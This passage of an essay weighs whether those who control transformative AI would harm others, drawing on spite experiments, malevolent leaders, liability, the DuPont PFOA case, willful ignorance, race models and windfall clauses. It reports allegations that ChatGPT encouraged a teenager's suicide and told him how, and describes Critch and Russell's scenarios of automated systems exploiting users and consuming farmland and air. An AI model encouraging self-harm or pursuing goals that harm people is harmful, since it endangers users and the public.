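Economists have tested for spite more directly by letting people destroy each other's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, ran 29 sessions with 116 people, mostly students, in groups of four who could not see one another. The players first bet for money. The two whose surnames came first in the alphabet could bet more in each round and then got an extra gift, and everyone knew this. These two entered the final stage with about £11 each on average, and the other two with about £6. All four could then destroy some of the others' money, paying between 2 and 25 pence for each pound. They made this decision once, anonymously, and kept none of the money they destroyed.

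In the sessions at Warwick University, 62.5 percent of the players paid to destroy other players' money, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. Raising the price made little difference until it reached 25 pence. Most of the players who paid destroyed at least as much of the richest other player's money as of the second richest's. Those who had not received gifts seemed to care mainly about whether other players deserved their money. These patterns suggest envy or a sense of fairness more than pleasure in destruction.

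Some of the favored players destroyed money too, although they were already ahead. Zizzo and Oswald think these players expected the others to attack them and retaliated in advance. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo made such retaliation pointless by carrying out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random after everyone had decided, so anyone whose decisions counted was safe from the others. Almost half of the players still paid to destroy money, so fear of attack cannot be the whole explanation.

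People sometimes destroy others' money even when everyone has the same amount, which makes envy a less likely motive. In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) gave both players in each pair some money and let them destroy each other's for free over several rounds. In one version, players could always tell if their partner had destroyed their money. In the other, chance also destroyed some of it, so players could not be sure their partner was responsible. Players destroyed money in almost 40 percent of decisions when they could hide it this way. When they could not hide it, they destroyed money in only 8.5 percent of decisions, according to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of such experiments by Jeon and Mago (2026).

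Repeated rounds give people time to start feuds, so Abbink and Herrmann ran a single-round version in 2011. Destroying a partner's money now cost a player a fifth of the amount destroyed. Jeon and Mago report that 25.8 percent of players destroyed their partner's money when they could hide having done it, and 10 percent did when they could not. But of those who did it secretly, 56.3 percent expected their partner to do the same to them.

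The experiments closest to a secure winner's position are those in which only one player can do damage. In a game by Abbink and de Haan, players could pay to wipe out their partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to strike back. The rate of destruction was 77.8 percent when both players could do this and zero when only one could. Simunovic and colleagues found that about half of their players attacked when both could, but only 4 percent did when the other player was powerless. When players were also given a way to defend themselves, most of those who had attacked chose that instead.

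Other one-sided experiments found more destruction. Jeon and Mago cite a rate of 15.5 percent in a study by Kessler and colleagues, and about 11 percent in a 2026 study of more than 400 Americans by Chowdhury and colleagues, where destruction was free. People in the American study destroyed more once they knew which political party the other person supported, so hostility towards a group can add to general spite. Together, these studies suggest that most destruction between equals comes from fear or retaliation, but a minority of people, perhaps up to about one in seven, will harm a stranger who cannot harm them.

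### From a few pounds to the whole economy

Destroying a few dollars of a stranger's windfall is a small wrong, and someone who does it may be horrified by the idea of making people starve, so we can't conclude that one in seven developers would ruin humanity for pleasure. Some players may also destroy money because they want to do something and the game gives them no other action. Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, accept that this could explain part of the behavior in the simplest games, but they cite an experiment that tried to control for it and still found destruction.

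Karakostas and colleagues combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, people took about 29 percent of their opportunities to reduce someone else's income without gaining financially themselves. The rate was 60 percent in games built around feuds, but 14 percent in games where people could punish and counter-punish one another after a chance to cooperate. Because the same people behave differently in different settings, probably no single rate of spite applies to the owners of an AI company.

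The evidence about people who are ahead is also mixed. Across all the games, players with a lucky head start destroyed money less often than players in equal pairs, as the Fehr–Schmidt function predicts. But this difference disappeared when Karakostas and colleagues looked only at the games designed to measure destruction and controlled for other features of the experiments.

Several findings suggest that the destructive behavior in these experiments is not merely a product of the laboratory. Karakostas and colleagues found more destruction in field experiments than in laboratories, and no sign that journals favor studies with nastier results. Jeon and Mago describe a study by Masclet and Rebière in which people playing for real money destroyed only slightly less than people making hypothetical choices. These findings don't show what people do when billions of dollars are at stake.

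Secrecy and shared responsibility may matter more than the size of the stakes. Players seemed to destroy less when people other than the victims could see what they did, although the evidence for this is thin. *Nastiness in Groups*, by Bauer and colleagues, found that people were more likely to destroy without any selfish benefit when they decided as part of a group. According to Jeon and Mago, the rate rose from roughly 4 to 13 percent, in samples totaling more than 10,000 people, because nobody could tell who was responsible. It fell sharply when group members had to justify their choices to one another. A company's board might therefore restrain a spiteful founder if its members must give reasons for their votes, or make matters worse if they can blame one another.

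### Malevolent people in power

The people who end up controlling transformative AI will not be a random sample of the population, and Althaus and Baumann (*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, 2020) worry that some of them will have unusually strong "dark" traits. They focus on four that psychologists have studied extensively. Machiavellian people manipulate others to get wealth or power. Narcissists have an inflated sense of their importance and crave admiration. Psychopaths are callous, bold and impulsive, and feel little guilt. Sadists enjoy causing pain. Most people have some of these traits to a slight degree, so Althaus and Baumann call someone malevolent only if at least some of the traits are very strong.

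Of these traits, only sadism is clearly a form of spite. Effective Thesis' *Reducing Risks from Malevolent Actors* gives a proposed definition of what the traits share, a tendency to pursue one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others". The value of *a* is near 0 for someone who disregards harm to others and negative for someone who provokes it for pleasure. Counting everyone with dark traits would therefore overstate how many people want others to suffer.

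The best prevalence estimates are for psychopathy. A 2021 meta-analysis by Sanz-García and colleagues estimated that about 4.5 percent of adults have it, but the figure was only 1.2 percent in studies that used the strictest common test. Extreme sadism is probably rarer, though researchers have measured it less. *What is malevolence?*, a later essay on defining and measuring these traits, warns that they can be hard to recognize and that people with them may also hold sincere moral convictions.

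Althaus and Baumann give two main reasons why malevolent people might be more common among the powerful. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people often want power more than others do, so they try harder to get it. And where the law is weak, people reluctant to betray or murder their rivals are at a disadvantage. The second reason applies less to companies competing under the law than to factions in a civil war. Power may also change people, so a developer with ordinary traits could become more callous after gaining it.

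People who have every comfort can still be cruel. Althaus and Baumann recount that Hitler had the execution of the men who tried to kill him in 1944 filmed and, according to Albert Speer, watched the film again and again. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torture, and Mao took pleasure in watching it. None of them needed their victims' money. Fear and revenge were certainly involved too, but neither explains why a ruler would enjoy watching people suffer.

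It is less clear how much these rulers' personalities contributed to the millions of deaths they caused. Althaus and Baumann think that fanatical ideologies have probably had a much bigger effect on history than the personalities of individual leaders. They add that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm. But Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less damage, which suggests that personality matters too. Althaus and Baumann consider the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers such as war and extremism fairly weak, and are only somewhat confident in the connection. *Risks from malevolent actors*, an 80,000 Hours profile for people choosing careers, rates the problem below the organization's top priorities because the organization knows of fewer promising ways to work on it.

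Screening leaders for these traits would be difficult because most tests rely on interviews or questionnaires, and an intelligent person can lie. *Reimagining malevolence* argues that the tests also tend to identify the people whose harmfulness is easiest to see, who may not be the most dangerous. A psychopath with good self-control may do more harm in the long run than a violent and impulsive one, who often ends up in prison. This is a reason to distrust confident judgments, favorable or unfavorable, about any particular founder's character.

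### What spite costs the powerful

Even if extreme spite is rare, it could matter a great deal when one person controls everything. Someone who might do no worse than torment his colleagues if he had no power could set up a permanent sadistic dictatorship if he had total control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 1,000 would hurt others on a large scale for pleasure, and that such people are ten times as likely as anyone else to win control of transformative AI. There would then be about a 1 percent chance of one of them winning control, and few people would accept that risk.

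The richer someone is, the less spite he also needs to be willing to spend resources on harming others. Suppose someone with logarithmic wants can spend 1,000 units to reduce the rest of humanity, again treated as one person, from 1,000 units to 1. The victims lose 6.9 in utility. If the spender has only 2,000 units, he gives up half his wealth and loses 0.69 in utility, so he will do it only if his *a* is below about −0.1. A winner with 1,000,000 units loses just 0.001 in utility and will do it if his *a* is below about −1/7,000. If the winner's wants approach a ceiling, even less spite is enough.

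The argument from abundance uses the same reasoning to conclude that generosity becomes cheap for the very rich. Great wealth lets people act on feelings, kind or cruel, that were previously too weak to affect their behavior. There is some reason to expect that these feelings would usually be kind, or at least not cruel. In the one-sided experiments that Jeon and Mago describe, where players could hurt someone who could not retaliate, at least 84 percent of players chose not to.

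## Indifference to those who bear the harm

Someone who would never pay to hurt a stranger may also be unwilling to pay to avoid hurting one. The fifth premise of the argument from abundance is that the developer has some regard for others. This premise matters most when harm is a by-product of something profitable, because a developer with no regard for others will then cause harm whenever avoiding it would leave the developer worse off.

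### When outsiders bear the loss

Economists use the term "external cost" for a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Suppose a company can spend $1 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost outsiders $1 trillion, so the precaution saves them $10 billion on average. But the company is worth $50 billion and cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves it at most $0.5 billion on average. A company that cares only about its own money will therefore skip the precaution.

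The company gains $0.5 billion by skipping the precaution, and outsiders lose $10 billion. By the earlier formula, the company has a motive to skip it unless its regard for others, *a*, is more than 0.05. An owner who valued a stranger's dollar at six cents of his own money would buy the precaution.

Legal liability is meant to produce the same result without relying on anyone's conscience, by making the company pay for the harm it does. The table shows how much the precaution would save the company under different rules, assuming it loses only what it has to pay.

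| Situation | Company's average saving | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Liable for everything, but owns only $50 billion | $0.5 billion | No |
| The same, but victims win in court only half the time | $0.25 billion | No |
| The law caps its liability at $10 billion | $0.1 billion | No |
| Liable for everything, and owns $200 billion | $2 billion | Yes |
| Owns $50 billion, but must insure against $200 billion of damage | up to $2 billion | Yes, if the insurer can check |
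| Liable for everything, and can pay $1 trillion | $10 billion | Yes |

Liability can't take more from a company than it has, so in this example it works only if the company has more than $100 billion to lose. Liability should therefore make Alphabet, which is worth more than $1 trillion, more careful than a start-up. But most of an AI company's value is the profit that investors expect it to make, and the disaster may wipe out that value before any victim can claim it. If the disaster would ruin the company anyway, liability gives it no further reason to be careful.

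Compulsory insurance helps because an insurer that must pay for the damage can charge careless companies more, but only if it can tell which companies are careless. If it charges everyone the same price, companies have even less reason to take precautions, since the insurer will pay for the damage. No single insurer could cover a loss of $1 trillion, but in this example $200 billion of cover is enough.

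Governments sometimes limit liability deliberately. The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance but caps what they owe after an accident, because few would otherwise have built reactors. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil instead proposes expanding liability for AI companies. He argues that courts should award punitive damages when a system does modest harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has money.

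### Indifference and carelessness

*TASRA*, by the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, bases its categories on a series of questions about who is accountable. The first is whether one group is mainly responsible for the technology. If so, the next questions are whether its creators expected a major effect on society, whether they expected a substantial risk, and whether they intended to harm anyone. Creators who expected a substantial risk but did not intend harm are willfully indifferent. Intended harm counts as state weaponization if the creators were acting for a government, and as criminal weaponization otherwise.

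Critch and Russell illustrate willful indifference with an invented company, X-corp. It uses an automated system to test changes to its product and keep those that bring in more users. The system ends up attracting users by making them cause problems for one another that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees worry that nobody is checking whether the product is good for its users, but there is never a convenient time to change a strategy that is making so much money. One of them arranges an outside audit. The auditors can't make sense of the system, and no law requires X-corp to make it understandable, so they find no fault and the company keeps growing.

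Nobody at X-corp set out to hurt its users. If asked whether they expected a substantial risk, the executives might have said "no", because they had avoided finding out. On a strict reading of the questions, we would then classify X-corp with well-meaning companies whose products turned out worse than expected. The classification therefore works best when we ask what the creators could easily have learned as well as what they believed.

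### Did pollution pay?

Something similar happened at the chemical company DuPont, whose West Virginia plant released PFOA, a chemical used in making Teflon, into the air, the ground and the local drinking water between 1951 and 2013. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) used internal documents disclosed in lawsuits to work out what DuPont's executives knew and what each of their options would have cost.

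By 1984, people inside DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic and built up in human blood. Employees quietly collected tap water from around a DuPont plant and found the chemical in it. Senior executives then met to decide whether to stop using PFOA, keep using it but reduce the pollution, or carry on as before. They understood that the company's medical and legal departments wanted to stop. DuPont carried on and more than doubled its production of the chemical.

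An incinerator would have cost DuPont $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Shapira and Zingales put its total cost at $18.8 million, with later payments discounted to their 1984 value. They estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million of damage to health, counting only six diseases among 70,000 people who lived nearby. DuPont expected to lose between $100 million and $200 million a year in profit if it had to replace PFOA, so there was a case for continuing to make Teflon, but doing so without the incinerator was unjustified from society's point of view.

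The incentives were different for DuPont's shareholders. The company eventually paid more than $1 billion in settlements and related costs, but most of this came 33 years after the meeting. Discounted at 1984 interest rates, the payments were worth only about $100 million in that year. If the executives cared only about the company's value, the incinerator was worth buying only if they thought the chance of having to pay was more than 19 percent.

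Shapira and Zingales doubt that the chance seemed that high, because DuPont was caught only after a series of unlikely events. A farming family whose cattle had died used a family connection to find a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. A DuPont lawyer had written candid emails about the problem without realizing that the victims' lawyers could obtain them. A West Virginia court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they fell ill. The victims' lawyers spent $70 million of settlement money on a health study rather than share it out. If each of these four events had an independent 50 percent chance, all four would happen only about 6 percent of the time.

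This argument probably understates the risk that DuPont faced. Almost any result looks improbable if we multiply the chances of every step that led to it, and the truth might have come out in some other way. The 19 percent figure also depends on the interest rate, since a lower rate would have given the future payments more weight.

Still, a little concern for the neighbors would probably have been enough to get the incinerator built. Suppose the executives saw a 10 percent chance of being caught. Skipping the incinerator then saved the company $18.8 million and cost it $10 million on average, a gain of $8.8 million. If the incinerator would have prevented all the damage to health, anyone who gave a dollar of harm to the neighbors the same weight as a three-cent loss to the company would have built it.

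The documents contain no clear evidence that DuPont's leaders consciously decided to hurt people. They were unsure how much damage PFOA did and chose not to find out. When the company's scientists asked in 1991 for money to study its effects, executives eventually refused and decided to "do the study after we are sued." They took more care with their own staff. After two of seven babies born to women who worked with PFOA had birth defects, DuPont moved women out of the unit but did not warn the public.

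Fear for their reputations did not stop the executives either. By the time the public heard about PFOA, those who had made the decisions in the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press. According to Shapira and Zingales, reputation deters better when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain.

They chose DuPont because such a respected company seemed unlikely to behave like this, so the case shows that it can happen but not how often. AI companies also control most of the information about their products' dangers. But a faulty AI system may do visible damage within days, which would bring lawsuits much sooner.

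### Choosing not to know

People also avoid learning about the harm they do, even when only a few dollars are at stake. *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) describes an experiment in which players could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5. About three-quarters chose the equal split. Other players also chose between $6 and $5 for themselves, but weren't told which choice was better for the stranger. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but nearly half didn't. When taking $6 did hurt the stranger, most players in this group took it.

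Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, repeated the test under double-blind conditions, controlled for other explanations, and got the same result.

The players who avoided the button may still have cared about the stranger. Someone who cared nothing for others would take the $6 even when the effect on the stranger was obvious, and most people did not. By the earlier formula, someone who chooses the equal split has an *a* of at least 0.25, because they give up $1 to give the stranger $4 more. Yet many people with that much regard for others apparently act as if their *a* were close to zero when they can avoid learning how their choice affects the stranger. A founder's kindness to people he meets may therefore be a poor guide to how he will treat people he never has to think about.

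*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* observes that people are much better at holding on to a biased belief when everyone around them shares it. If nobody at an AI company orders a test for some danger, each employee can assume that the danger is small. A law that required the company to run the test and publish the results could therefore change the company's behavior without making anyone care more about the public.

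### ChatGPT in court

Lawsuits against AI companies are beginning to show whether liability will make the companies pay for harm. The law firm K&L Gates, in *AI Product Liability* (2026), expects many of these cases to rely on product liability, the law on defective goods. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot counts as a product.

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life and told him how, and that the company put profit ahead of children's safety. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It blames his "misuse" of the product and points out that its terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). The company also claims that he had told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts began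 at 11, years before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

In February 2026, a San Francisco court ordered that twelve such cases be coordinated (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Raines' case is one of them (The Volokh Conspiracy, *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). That December, families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

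Adam Raine used ChatGPT, and a company has some commercial reason to protect its users. That reason did not extend to the victims of a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. An 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account for gun violence eight months earlier, and the company had closed it without telling the police. She opened another, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting.

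Victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators wanted to alert the police, and that the public relations team overruled them. NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026) quotes the company's denial that public relations or politics played any part. In November, OpenAI told the court that it should not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, 2026).

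If the allegations are true, the company skipped an easy precaution to protect its image, much as an indifferent developer would. If OpenAI is right, its staff made a difficult judgment that turned out terribly. Reporting users can also harm outsiders, since the police may visit someone who was only writing a crime novel. We can't tell which account is correct just from the fact that nobody called the police, but internal documents might settle it, as they did with DuPont.

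The cases do show that an AI company can be sued quickly. The Raines sued OpenAI less than a year after their son began using ChatGPT, and in October 2026 eight state attorneys general brought their own suits (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI's executives can't expect any large payment to fall on their successors, as DuPont's executives could.

### When the developer could die too

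A developer would bear some of the harm from a disaster that killed everyone, but their own life is a tiny part of what would be lost. Suppose a founder would pay $1 million to lower his chance of death by a hundredth of a percentage point, and each of the other eight billion people would pay $100 for the same reduction. A precaution that reduced everyone's risk by this amount would be worth $800 billion to the others. If it cost the founder $10 million, he would not buy it for his own sake.

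How much danger a self-interested developer accepts also depends on what he could gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, but each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained.

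At first, they value a year of life at six times a year's consumption. Using AI for another year gains them a tenth of a year's consumption, and the risk loses them 1 percent of six, or 0.06, so they go ahead. As they grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters relatively more. They stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

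If people's utility is logarithmic in consumption, they stop after 40 years, when consumption is about 55 times as large and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. In another version of the model, where utility approaches a ceiling, they stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of roughly 4 percent.

Jones models society as a whole, but his model suggests that a rich founder should be more cautious than most people. Someone with logarithmic utility who already consumes 55 times the average would never start using AI on these terms. If his utility approached a ceiling and he consumed 1,000 times the average, he would refuse even a 1-in-7,000 chance of death in return for unlimited wealth. A selfish founder would then have reason to avoid risking other people's lives, because he could not do so without risking his own.

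This protection is much weaker if he has logarithmic wants and winning would multiply his consumption by a million. Even if he already consumed 1,000 times the average, he would accept up to about a 52 percent chance of death. The protection also weakens if AI could extend his life. Jones finds that people will accept much more risk in that case, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra consumption.

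In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people who are already alive, and compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, but would live for about 1,400 years if they always had the low death rate of a healthy young adult. If superintelligence could keep their death rate that low, launching it would raise their life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97 percent.

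That figure compares launching now with never launching, and waiting may be better than either. Bostrom's fuller models include progress in safety research, and in them it is often best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. For a selfish founder, the best time to launch would also depend on his age.

Suppose a five-year delay would cut the risk of disaster from 20 to 10 percent. A 40-year-old has about a 99 percent chance of surviving the delay, so waiting raises his chance of reaching a very long life from 80 to 89 percent. An 85-year-old has only about a 60 percent chance of surviving it, so waiting lowers his chance from 80 to about 54 percent. The delay is worthwhile for anyone with less than about an 11 percent chance of dying during it, which includes most people under 70. The heads of the leading American AI companies are mostly in their forties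 and fifties, so by this calculation they should want to wait, unless they expect a rival to go first.

Self-preservation also does nothing to prevent harm the developer expects to escape. He may own the only vaccine against an engineered disease, or live comfortably while his machines put millions of people out of work.

### When owners no longer need workers

Such an owner could keep doing harm after the race ended. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could remove powerful people's reasons to invest in everyone else. Companies need skilled workers and governments need taxes from their wages, so both benefit from schools, hospitals and roads. If machines did all the work, owners and governments could become rich without investing in other people.

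Drago and Laine compare the danger to the "resource curse", in which rulers who live on oil revenue don't depend on their people and so neglect them. Workers would also lose the power to strike, since nobody would need their labor. Drago and Laine do not think this is inevitable and want to spread AI's capabilities widely and strengthen democratic institutions.

If an owner closes a school because he no longer needs its graduates, and he has also replaced the parents at work with machines, the families are worse off than they would have been without him. By the counterfactual standard he has harmed them, though he may feel that he is only withholding a gift.

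The history of oil states suggests that governments can provide for their citizens even when they have little need for their labor. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the revenue for its citizens. Kuwait and Qatar are not full democracies, but they give their citizens generous benefits. Their rulers may do this out of concern for citizens or to prevent unrest, and a developer that nobody could threaten would have only the first reason. Migrant workers do much of the labor in both countries but receive far less than citizens do, so a ruler's concern may extend only to people he considers his own.

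The best reply to Drago and Laine is the earlier point that when giving is cheap, even slight regard for others is enough to motivate large gifts. Giving $10,000 a year to each of eight billion people would cost $80 trillion, roughly two-thirds of current world output. In an economy a thousand times as large, it would cost less than 0.1 percent of output. Few people would let others starve to save so small a share.

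However, the experiments on willful ignorance suggest that people who care somewhat about others may not act on that concern if they can avoid seeing how their choices affect them. A winner surrounded by machines may never have to learn how the rest of humanity is doing. Regular reports from people who depend on him might then matter as much as his character.

Another weakness in the reply is that feeding people may be cheap while leaving their surroundings fit to live in is expensive. Critch and Russell tell a story about automated companies that trade mainly with one another and no longer need human workers or customers. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and even the oxygen in the air.

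A simpler example is heat. If industry on Earth used a thousand times as much energy as it does today, its waste heat alone would equal about a sixth of the energy the planet absorbs from the Sun, and could warm the planet by ten degrees Celsius or more. The owner could move his factories into space, but the cost would grow with the size of his industry. If protecting other people took a tenth of his resources instead of a thousandth, and he had logarithmic wants, he would have to care about them about a hundred times as much to do it.

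The number of owners has opposite effects on these two problems. If a thousand people equally shared an economy a thousand times the size of today's, one generous owner could feed everybody with less than his own share, but he couldn't keep the planet cool if the other 999 kept heating it.

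## Whether sharing the benefits removes the motives

Before anyone wins the race to build transformative AI, developers could promise to share what the winner gains. The promise would spread the money more widely. It might also change how developers behave during the race, because a company that expects to do well even if it loses has less reason to cut safety measures or attack whoever is ahead.

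### Agreeing before anyone wins

One of Yudkowsky's aims in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) was to design a superintelligence without giving people alive today a motive to fight over its "initial dynamic", the procedure it would start with to work out what to do. He proposed that the superintelligence find out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were, and act on the wishes that agreed. The programmers would have no more say than anyone else, so people would have less to gain from seizing the project.

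Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks what advice people would give a programmer if they could not mention their own names, and expects nobody but Dennis would then advise listening to Dennis. He applies a similar test to al-Qaeda programmers who are cautious enough to fear they have made mistakes. They ask what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was writing the same program. The American would ignore advice to follow the Qur'an, so they look for advice both sides could accept, such as consulting the considered wishes of the whole world.

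This only works on people willing to take the test. Yudkowsky excludes projects run by people like Dennis, then asks whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over. He admits he doesn't know. A self-interested developer is a milder version of Dennis, but might still accept an impartial rule if it thought someone else would probably win.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an online encyclopedia entry on the proposal, compares such rivals to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI to start from the other's figure, but both may be happy for it to work out the answer from the evidence. They will find it easier to agree to this before the AI answers, because neither knows yet who will be disappointed.

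In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom proposed the "common good principle" that people should develop superintelligence only for everyone's benefit and in line with widely shared ethical ideals. A company could still keep all its profits up to a ceiling of, for example, a trillion dollars a year, and divide anything above that among all of humanity. Bostrom thought this promise would cost a company almost nothing, since hardly any company expects to earn that much.

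### The windfall clause

O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, developed Bostrom's suggestion into a proposed contract. A windfall clause is a binding promise, made in advance, to give away part of any extremely large profits from AI. Their example works like income tax, with a higher rate for each bracket of profit:

| Part of the company's annual profit, as a share of world output | How much of that part it gives away |
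|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent of the next $2,412 billion and 20 percent of the remaining $2,320 billion. In total, it owes about $488 billion, slightly less than a tenth of its profit. Divided equally among ten billion people, that would be about $49 each.

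A company would owe far more under the clause in an economy as large as the argument from abundance assumes. If world output were a thousand times what it is today and one company's profits made up half of it, the company would owe almost 22 percent of world output, or more than $3 million a year for each person now alive.

O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of world output, so Apple would have owed nothing. They found no company in history whose profits had reached 1 percent.

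A company that cares only about itself might still sign, because the promise costs little at first and could immediately help it attract employees and customers, and make governments less inclined to tax it heavily or seize its assets. O'Keefe and colleagues think that American law would allow the promise even though directors must serve their company's interests, because courts should judge it by its expected cost when the directors made it. They compare it to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which seemed a reasonable reward for running a small company and later brought him more than $5.3 billion before tax.

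The same reasoning implies that companies should sign early. Once a company has a good chance of a windfall, the promise becomes expensive, and a selfish company will no longer want to make it.

### How a share slows a race

Sharing can also make the race safer. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams cut safety because they would much rather win than lose, and giving the loser a share makes losing less bad. Suppose that two teams value any share of the prize in proportion to its size, and that the loser would otherwise get nothing, so their enmity, *e*, is 1. If the winner gives the loser a third of the prize, the loser has half as much as the winner. Losing is then halfway between winning and a disaster, so *e* falls to 0.5.

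When *μ* is 1 and the teams know nothing about their capabilities, this lowers the chance of disaster from 50 percent to 0. When every team's capability is public, the chance falls from 67 percent to 42 percent. Some risk remains in that case because a team whose lead is smaller than 0.5 still has to cut safety to stay ahead.

Few companies would readily give a rival a third of everything they won, but a much smaller share is enough if the teams' wants are easier to satisfy. Suppose the prize is 1,000,000 units, and a team is left with 1 unit if there is a disaster or if it loses and gets no share. Each team's utility is the natural logarithm of the units it has, and the winner gives the loser 1 percent of the prize. The winner then has 990,000 units and a utility of about 13.81, while the loser has 10,000 units and a utility of about 9.21. The loser gets two-thirds of the winner's utility,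 so *e* is about 0.33 and the chance of disaster with public information is about 30 percent.

The table gives this chance for other shares and for the three kinds of wants used earlier, again with two teams, a *μ* of 1 and public information.

| Share that the loser gets | Linear wants | Logarithmic wants | Wants that approach a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.1% | 67% | 42% | 9% |
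| 1% | 66% | 30% | 1% |
| 10% | 63% | 15% | 0.1% |
| One third | 42% | 5% | 0.02% |

Giving the losers a thousandth of the prize lowers the risk as much for teams with logarithmic utility as giving them a third does for teams with linear utility. A larger prize also lowers the risk. With a prize of a trillion units instead of a million, a 1 percent share would lower the risk for teams with logarithmic utility to about 16 percent. Bostrom's point that a tiny share could be enough for a very good life therefore applies to the losers of a race as well as to the public, unless the losers are zealots whose desire for more hardly weakens as they gain more.

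The figures probably exaggerate how much sharing helps, because they are based on the assumption that losing without a share is as bad for a team as a disaster. If a disaster would kill the team, *e* is lower even before any sharing, so sharing makes less difference.

### When companies would sign

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a windfall clause to the same race model. The winner gives money to good causes rather than to the losing team, so the effect depends on how much the companies value those causes. A company's "donation enmity" is 0 if it values a donation as much as keeping the money, and 1 if it considers the donation no better than a disaster.

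If the companies pledge the entire prize, the winner ends up no better off than the losers. Nobody has a reason to race, so everyone chooses total safety. Whether the companies gain from this depends on how dangerous the race would otherwise have been. With two companies, a *μ* of 2 and an *e* of 0.5, they gain as long as their donation enmity is no more than about 0.4.

Companies have a stronger reason to sign the pledge when the race is more dangerous. When *μ* and *e* are both 1 and capabilities are public, each of two companies has a one-in-six chance of winning without a disaster. By Bova and colleagues' formula, a company would gain by pledging the whole prize if it valued donating the prize at more than a sixth of the value of keeping it. With five companies, that threshold falls to a thirtieth.

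A company that already knows it is ahead may also gain. Suppose its lead is 0.5 and *e* is 1, so it must accept a 50 percent risk of disaster to stay ahead. Suppose also that it values a donated dollar at 60 cents. If every company pledges to donate 62.5 percent of the prize, the leader can choose total safety and still win. The pledge costs it the equivalent of a quarter of the prize, but its chance of success doubles, so its expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

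Bova and colleagues conclude that companies that signed the clause early would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead, although the leader might ask for a smaller pledge. The exception is a company so far ahead that it can already be completely safe without losing its lead, because it would pay under the clause and get nothing in return.

These results assume that the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, and that the companies trust one another to pay. The model can explain why a company would stay in the agreement during the race, but not why it would pay after winning. Once the leader in the example has built its AI safely, it could raise its payoff from 0.75 to 1 by keeping everything.

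### Who gets the money

A donation enmity of 0.4 means a company finds giving the prize away 60 percent as good as keeping it. That is generous for a self-interested developer. If the companies don't value the donations at all, a partial pledge makes no difference to how they race. The winner keeps less, but the loser still gets nothing, so *e* stays at 1. To slow a race between selfish companies, some of the money has to reach the losing companies or something they care about.

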